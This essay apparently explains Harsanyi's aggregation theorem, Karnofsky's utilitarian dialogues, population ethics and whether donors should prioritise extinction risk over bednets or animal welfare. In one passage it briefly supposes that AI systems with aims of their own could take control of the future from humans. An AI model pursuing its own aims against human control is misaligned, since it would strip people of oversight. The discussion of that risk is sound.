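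The philosopher John Broome, who defends a version of Harsanyi's argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991), doubts that we have a clear idea of how much better one life is than another before we consider gambles. If he is right, we can define amounts of welfare in terms of gambles, which makes Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition.

Greaves gives a similar defense in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that "well-being" was vague in the way that "twice as big" is vague for cubic boxes. People agree about which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Harsanyi, she argues, chose one way to make "well-being" precise. She considers other measures, such as the number of distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or the firing rate of whichever neurons produce it. But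 there may be many distinguishable steps between two states that hardly differ in importance. A scale based on gambles at least comes from judgments about what is better for people.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome's approach identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it inadequate as a moral justification. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) instead start with an observer who already adds up welfare. They show that if this observer also satisfies expected utility theory and the Pareto principle, the welfare numbers must themselves represent people's preferences among gambles. Greaves objects that this approach assumes "welfare" had a definite quantitative meaning to begin with.

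Greaves seems right that much of the dispute is about words. Someone who adds up square roots of welfare and someone who calls those square roots "welfare" will rank every outcome the same way. The dispute also matters less for thin utilitarianism, which doesn't require a full theory of welfare. Enough small benefits outweigh a large one whether we add welfare or its square root: raising one person's welfare from 0 to 100 is worth as much as raising ten people's from 0 to 1 if we add square roots, or a hundred people's if we add welfare itself.

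### Comparing one person with another

Expected utility theory gives each person a scale but no common unit. We can multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10 and they will represent what is better for him just as well. In Karnofsky's example, Alice has 10 and Bob has 20 in one situation, while Alice has 25 and Bob has 10 in another. The second total is higher, by 35 to 30. If we multiply Bob's numbers by 10, the first is higher, by 210 to 125. So "count everyone equally" has no definite meaning until we choose the units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales themselves are meaningful.

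Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding well-being requires much more than a ranking of who is better off. Similarly, we can't add up runners' times if we know only the order in which they finished.

Karnofsky mentions three ways to find a common unit of welfare. Hedonists can measure everyone's welfare by pleasure and pain, if these have natural quantities, but Karnofsky isn't a hedonist. One proposed unit is the smallest change in pleasure that a person can notice. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, a more sensitive person would gain more from the same improvement in circumstances.

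A second way is the veil of ignorance, where we imagine choosing a society without knowing who we will be in it. Harsanyi proposed this in 1953, giving the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, and argued that a rational chooser would maximize average utility. With a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as maximizing the total. John Rawls, who later made the idea famous, thought people behind the veil would make the worst-off as well off as possible. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know what all rational people would choose.

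Even if they did agree, the chooser would have to judge whether being Alice with bananas is better than being Bob with oranges, which is the comparison we wanted to make. Greaves and Lederman (2018) conclude in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that preferences about being other people are not a promising basis for such comparisons if welfare is getting what one wants. Karnofsky favors a similar theory of welfare. The veil is even less help with animals. Chickens outnumber humans, so someone with an equal chance of being any human or chicken would probably be a chicken. Giving them that chance already assumes that chickens count as much as people.

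The third way, variance normalization, is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. This treats people alike in one sense, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the options decide what one person has for lunch and whether another lives, it would count those stakes as equal, which seems unfair. With chickens, it would assume that the range from the worst chicken life to the best matters as much as the human range.

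Perhaps we don't need a common unit for different people's well-being. Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* that when we judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are judging that it is bigger. The theorem's weights would then give us the comparisons between people. Nebel rejected this view in a comment on Karnofsky's essay and said he preferred an independent way to make comparisons. But he argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) that the theorem itself doesn't need interpersonal comparisons, because the weights can have units of their own. Similarly, a shop can multiply kilograms of flour by a price per kilogram and liters of milk by a price per liter, then add the results, without implying that a kilogram is more or less than a liter.

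Karnofsky chooses weights that seem fair to him, without claiming a principle behind them. The weights correct for arbitrary scales, so if someone's utilities were typically 1,000 times larger than everyone else's, he would give that person a weight of 1/1,000. They also express value judgments, and he allows that one might count animals for less simply because one values their interests less, even if they feel as much as humans do. On Broome's view this makes no sense, because a benefit that counts for less is a smaller benefit.

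Karnofsky thinks that most of utilitarianism's controversial conclusions follow from almost any weights that are "ballpark reasonable". This is plausible for comparisons among humans. In his example, $1 billion could avert 500,000 deaths from malaria or help about 67,000 American students. Even if finishing high school were as valuable as escaping death, a donor who preferred to help the students would have to give a child abroad less than about 13% of the weight of a student at home.

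It is much less plausible for chickens. Suppose the same money could help either one human or 1,000 chickens, and each individual would gain one unit on its own scale. If a chicken's weight is 1% of a human's, the chickens' total benefit is ten times the human's. At 0.1% the two are equal, and at 0.01% the human's benefit is ten times the chickens'. It is hard to see why one of these weights would be reasonable and the others not.

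Rough comparisons of well-being can still settle some choices. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, finds that even very weak assumptions about how people's well-being compares can rule out most of the options. If reasonable weights for a chicken run from 0.01% to 1% of a human's, a donor should help one human when the same money would help fewer than 100 chickens, and the chickens when it would help more than 10,000. Between those numbers, the answer depends on the weight, so the argument that the money can help more than 100 times as many chickens is not enough to put chickens first.

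## Does the argument justify putting future people and AI risk first?

Karnofsky includes people who may never exist among his "utility legions", groups so large that small benefits to each member can outweigh everything else. Harsanyi's theorem alone doesn't justify including them, because it compares outcomes for a fixed set of people, and preventing extinction changes who will exist.

### From a fixed population to a changing one

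Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that very different views about population rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and the average view ranks them by the average. Two people with a well-being of 10 each have a total of 20 and an average of 10, while three people with 8 each have a total of 24 and an average of 8. The total view therefore favors the three people, and the average view favors the two. Someone can accept everything Harsanyi proved and still hold either view.

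The Pareto principle doesn't settle whether creating people is good, because it is unclear whether existing is better for a person than never existing. If the person never exists, nobody is worse off. The argument therefore needs a further premise, and the simplest is to include everyone who could ever exist and treat existence as a benefit to anyone who would prefer their life to not existing. If the number of possible people is finite and each counts equally, the theorem then leads to the total view.

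The zero point of the scale also begins to matter when populations differ in size. In a fixed population, adding 5 to everyone's utility never changes the ranking. But two people at 10 have a higher total than three people at 6 (20 to 18), and if we add 5 to each life, the three people have the higher total (33 to 30). Defenders of the total view usually put zero at the point where a life becomes worth living.

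Economists have extended Harsanyi's approach to cases where it is uncertain who will exist. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, proved three such theorems. The main premise of the first is that, if one possible person would have a better life than another, it is better for the first to be the one more likely to exist. Together with some standard premises, this implies that the value of an outcome with n people is

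V = [g(u1) − g(c)] + … + [g(un) − g(c)]

Here g is an increasing function that can give extra weight to the worse off, and c is the critical level. Adding a life above c makes the world better, and adding one below c makes it worse. The total view is the special case where g leaves utility unchanged and c is 0.

The theorems don't determine c, but the value of adding future people depends heavily on it. Suppose there will be 10^16 future people, each with a utility of 1. On the total view, their lives add 10^16 to the value of the world. If c is 2 instead, they subtract 10^16, which counts in favor of extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes an economy run by digital copies of human minds, most of which exist for only minutes or hours to do one task. With a high critical level, this future looks like a moral catastrophe,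 though it might be very good on the total view.

*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives a similar formula from a premise that concerns only people who are certain to exist. The premise never compares a life with non-existence, so an argument for future people can be made without claiming that existing benefits anyone. The argument still needs a critical level, which is a judgment about which extra lives make the world better.

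### The dialogue on extra lives

In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* (2022), Karnofsky has his utilitarian and non-utilitarian sides debate again. The utilitarian supposes that if humanity survives, and perhaps spreads across the galaxy, 10^18 people might eventually live. He gives this a 1% chance, so the expected number is 10^16, compared with about 10^10 alive today. He then imagines all these people in one place while a donor asks whether to help the living or make extinction slightly less likely. Nearly everyone in the crowd is a potential person, and he thinks they would find it obvious that the donor should reduce the risk of extinction.

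The skeptic replies that making someone more likely to exist doesn't benefit that person. He cares about the victims of climate change eighty years from now, but only about how well their lives go. The utilitarian answers that climate policy also changes who exists, because any large change in the world affects which sperm fertilize which eggs. The policy replaces one set of future people with a different, better-off set. So the skeptic states his view more carefully. For a given number of people, it is better if they are better off, but adding more people with good lives is neutral.

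The utilitarian tests this with three worlds, rating lives out of 10.

| World | Future population |
|---|---|
| A | 5 billion people at 8 |
| B | 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7 |
| C | 10 billion people at 8 |

World B seems better than World A, since the first 5 billion people are slightly better off and adding the others is supposed to be neutral. World C seems better still, since half the population loses 0.1 and the other half gains 1. So C is better than A, but the only difference between them is that C has twice as many people, which means adding people isn't neutral. The skeptic wonders whether adding people might be bad, but then extinction would be wonderful, which he doesn't believe.

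He could have resisted the first step. Perhaps "neutral" means that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, but not exactly as good either. Two careers can be like this, and a small pay rise in one doesn't make it better than the other. Similarly, the gain from 8 to 8.1 might not make B better than A. This view gives up completeness, and Gustafsson and colleagues think this is too much to give up. Without completeness, climate policy might be no better than a large rise in temperature, because the two futures contain different people.

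The second challenge concerns bad lives. The skeptic agrees that preventing a distant dystopia whose inhabitants wish they didn't exist would be enormously valuable. But if bad lives are bad and good lives are neutral, every new life risks a bad outcome with no chance of a good one, and extinction again looks like a great good. Suppose survival brings a 99% chance of 10^18 flourishing people and a 1% chance of 10^18 people in a horrible dystopia. To think this gamble is worth taking, one must think the flourishing civilization is at least about 1% as good as the dystopia is bad. The interests of the 8 billion people alive now are unlikely to outweigh the risk, because the expected number of horrible lives is 10^16, more than a million times as many.

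The skeptic offers his own counterexample, the very repugnant conclusion. World D has 10^18 flourishing people. World E has 10^18 people who suffer horribly, plus a larger number N whose lives are mediocre but worth living. On the total view, E is better if N is large enough. If a flourishing life is worth 10, a horrible one −10 and a mediocre one 0.1, E is better when it has more than 200 mediocre lives for each horrible one.

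The blogger Matt Ball, in *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022), replied that there is no such N, because no number of other lives can offset horrible suffering. He argued that only individuals suffer and nobody experiences the total. That is true, but Harsanyi's argument doesn't depend on anyone experiencing the total. It derives the sum from what is better for individuals. His claim that nothing offsets horrible suffering is a more serious alternative, but it gives up continuity and so has the same trouble with small everyday risks as giving absolute priority to preventing deaths. It also makes survival hard to defend, since any civilization of 10^18 people will probably include some who suffer horribly.

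The philosopher Derek Parfit called a view that would resolve all these conflicts "theory X." Nobody has found it, and Greaves describes a series of theorems proving that no view can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions, so choosing a view means choosing which intuition to give up. Karnofsky's utilitarian side gives up the intuition against the very repugnant conclusion and accepts the total view. He likes its simplicity, and he suspects that people recoil from World E partly because they can't grasp how large N would be. He also asks the skeptic to imagine that someone made great sacrifices to save the skeptic's ancestors a thousand years ago, and whether the skeptic would count his own existence among the good that person did. Many people would, but being glad to exist doesn't show that they would have lost anything by never existing.

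The skeptic ends up feeling that his opponent has tricked him into thinking there is no alternative. He doubts he needs a theory of population, since he can give his money to preventing deaths and improving education. He also proposes a compromise in which extra lives are good but matter less beyond some point, or can never outweigh helping people who already exist. The utilitarian objects that this violates other-centered ethics, under which enough of any benefit can outweigh everything else.

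This objection goes beyond what Harsanyi proved. Greaves discusses "variable value" views, on which an extra life adds less as the population grows. When the population is fixed, they rank outcomes as utilitarianism does, so they are compatible with all of Harsanyi's premises. But they sometimes imply that adding a few miserable lives is better than adding many lives that are good but below average. They also conflict with a premise in one of Spears and Zuber's theorems, under which 10 billion lives are exactly as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion equally good ones. These are reasons to reject variable value views, but they depend on premises about population beyond Harsanyi's.

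The compromise may also achieve less than the skeptic hopes. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many views that don't simply add up lives nearly agree with ones that do, provided enough other beings exist whatever we choose. On the average view, for instance, the average well-being of those others comes to function as a critical level, above which an added life makes the world better. Mogensen notes that most animals in Earth's history have been wild, and if their lives were mostly miserable, that level is below zero. Adding human lives would then usually make the world better.

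### How large a cut in risk is enough?

The utilitarian compares a donor preventing 10,000 deaths today, which he calls a very high aim, with a donor reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million (1% of 1% of 1% of 1%). With 10^16 expected future people, that reduction is worth 100 million lives, 10,000 times as many.

Karnofsky doesn't repeat the calculation for only the people alive now. If extinction would kill all 8 billion of them, the same cut in risk would save 80 lives in expectation, far fewer than the other option's 10,000. The two options break even when the cut is 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 800,000.

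| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives, counting only people alive now | Expected lives, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |

A donor who can cut extinction risk by more than 1 in 800,000 should do that rather than prevent 10,000 deaths, even if future people count for nothing. For cuts between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in a trillion, the choice depends on population ethics.

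What a donor can achieve depends largely on how big the risk is. In Karnofsky's earlier example, $1 billion spent on bednets averts 500,000 deaths. To save as many living people, $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 16,000. If AI poses a 10% risk, removing a thousandth of it is more than enough. If AI poses a risk of 1 in 10,000, the money would have to remove more than 60% of it. These estimates are much less certain than the cost of a bednet, because nobody can observe how much a grant lowered the chance of extinction.

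Karnofsky sympathizes with both sides of the dialogue. If the arguments in it and the earlier ones were the only reasons to work on existential risk, he would spend "a chunk" of $1 billion on it, but probably not the majority. He finds a different argument for working on AI more compelling, because it requires no unusual views about population.

He set out that argument in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. AI could automate scientific and technological research this century, which could speed up progress enormously and shape the long-run future. If the AI systems had aims of their own, humans might lose control of what happened next. In the dialogue, Karnofsky says he cares about such risks mostly because they are very large and very neglected. He thinks they would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people they affect were much lower.

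### Why Karnofsky gives the view less than half the money

In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky explained his reservations about "hardcore utilitarianism". People who hold this view try to maximize pleasure minus pain, and some of them thought Open Philanthropy should fund only work on the long-term future, or even only AI. Karnofsky had moved significantly toward their view but was still less than half convinced, and he thought it should guide less than half of a large pool of money.

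When two options are similar, Karnofsky prefers the one that helps more people. He is less sure that one can compare all options on a single scale. He doubts that there is a correct answer to whether raising the odds that many people will exist is better than reducing malaria or helping chickens.

The view can still have a large influence on someone who is less than half convinced of it. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Ord, considers a donor who weighs each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. As the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favors the total view and critical-level views, even if the donor thinks them unlikely. Someone who gives the total view a 1% chance could still count 100 million future lives as 1 million, which is far more than 10,000. Karnofsky rejects this method and divides the money between outlooks.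 This prevents huge numbers from determining where all the money goes, but he has no formula for the shares and calls himself "basically unprincipled on ethics".

Karnofsky offers a thought experiment for people who think they are hardcore utilitarians. An asteroid is about to destroy Cleveland, and you can stop it for 35 cents, with no effect on the long-run future. A hardcore utilitarian would have to let the city die and give the 35 cents to an organization working on extinction risk. Whether this follows depends on the numbers. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 16,000, then 35 cents saves about 220 of the 10^16 future lives in expectation, far fewer than Cleveland's population. But in the same interview Karnofsky mentions an estimate of 10^50 future people, and with that figure the donation would save more lives in expectation than stopping the asteroid.

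Karnofsky still holds to his non-utilitarian moral rules and thinks ethics probably has to allow some partiality, such as caring more about one's own family for no good reason.

His main theoretical objection is that impartiality fails if the universe is infinite. He takes impartiality to mean, at a minimum, caring equally about any two physically identical people. In an infinite universe, a dollar given to charity might help and hurt infinitely many people. If we list them so that it helps one person, then hurts 1,000, and so on forever, we can reorder the same people so that it helps 1,000 for each one it hurts. The sum therefore has no definite value. The problem remains even if we think the universe is probably finite because, as Tarsney and Wilkinson explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option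 infinite or undefined.

The Pareto principle also faces a problem when there are infinitely many people. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) describes a hotel with infinitely many guests in two teams. Each team has a first group of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512, and so on. The hotel can run either of two lotteries, both decided by the same coin flips.

- **One team wins.** A coin toss picks a team. The hotel then flips a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n flips, the nth group of that team gets cake.
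- **Both teams can win.** If the first flip lands heads, nobody gets cake. If the first heads comes on flip n + 1, the nth group of both teams gets cake.

Every guest has the same chance of cake in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the two lotteries are equally good. But the first lottery always hands out more cake. If the first heads comes on the second flip, for example, the first lottery gives cake to 16 people and the second to only 4. So the principle conflicts with the idea that if one option is certain to turn out better than another, we should rank it higher.

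Karnofsky would keep the Pareto principle and give up impartiality. He says total utilitarianism "can't work at all", and he prefers a variant called UDASSA, which weights each person according to how long a computer program has to be to pick them out. The weights add up to a finite number, so the infinities disappear. The system is arbitrary, since the weights depend on the choice of programming language, but Karnofsky considers it the most plausible of the neat theories. He gives it a decent share of his thinking, though not a majority.

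Discounting of this kind also weakens the argument for utility legions. If the weights of infinitely many people add up to a finite number, the weights must shrink toward zero. Some harms may then be too large for any number of small benefits to outweigh, as with the weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A legion of 10^16 people could still dominate, but only if the discount leaves them enough weight.

Karnofsky still said in the 80,000 Hours interview that "we should be mostly focused on AI risk", though not exclusively, and he was glad that Open Philanthropy also funded other things. He had no intention of closing its farm animal program, which he believed was the most effective funder in its field. He agreed with the hardcore utilitarians about AI but thought they had the argument backwards, because they started from the size of the future and then looked for the biggest threat to it. His own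 argument began with the evidence that people are living through an extraordinary period, in which AI should matter to them whatever their philosophy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that if AI could plausibly cause extinction within ten years, saving the people alive now is reason enough to work on it.

New evidence affects these two reasons differently. Suppose researchers lowered their estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.01%, and $1 billion could still remove a thousandth of it. That would save 800 living people in expectation, compared with 500,000 through bednets, so a donor who cared only about living people should move the money to bednets. A donor who counted 10^16 future people would still expect to save a billion lives and would keep the money on reducing the risk.
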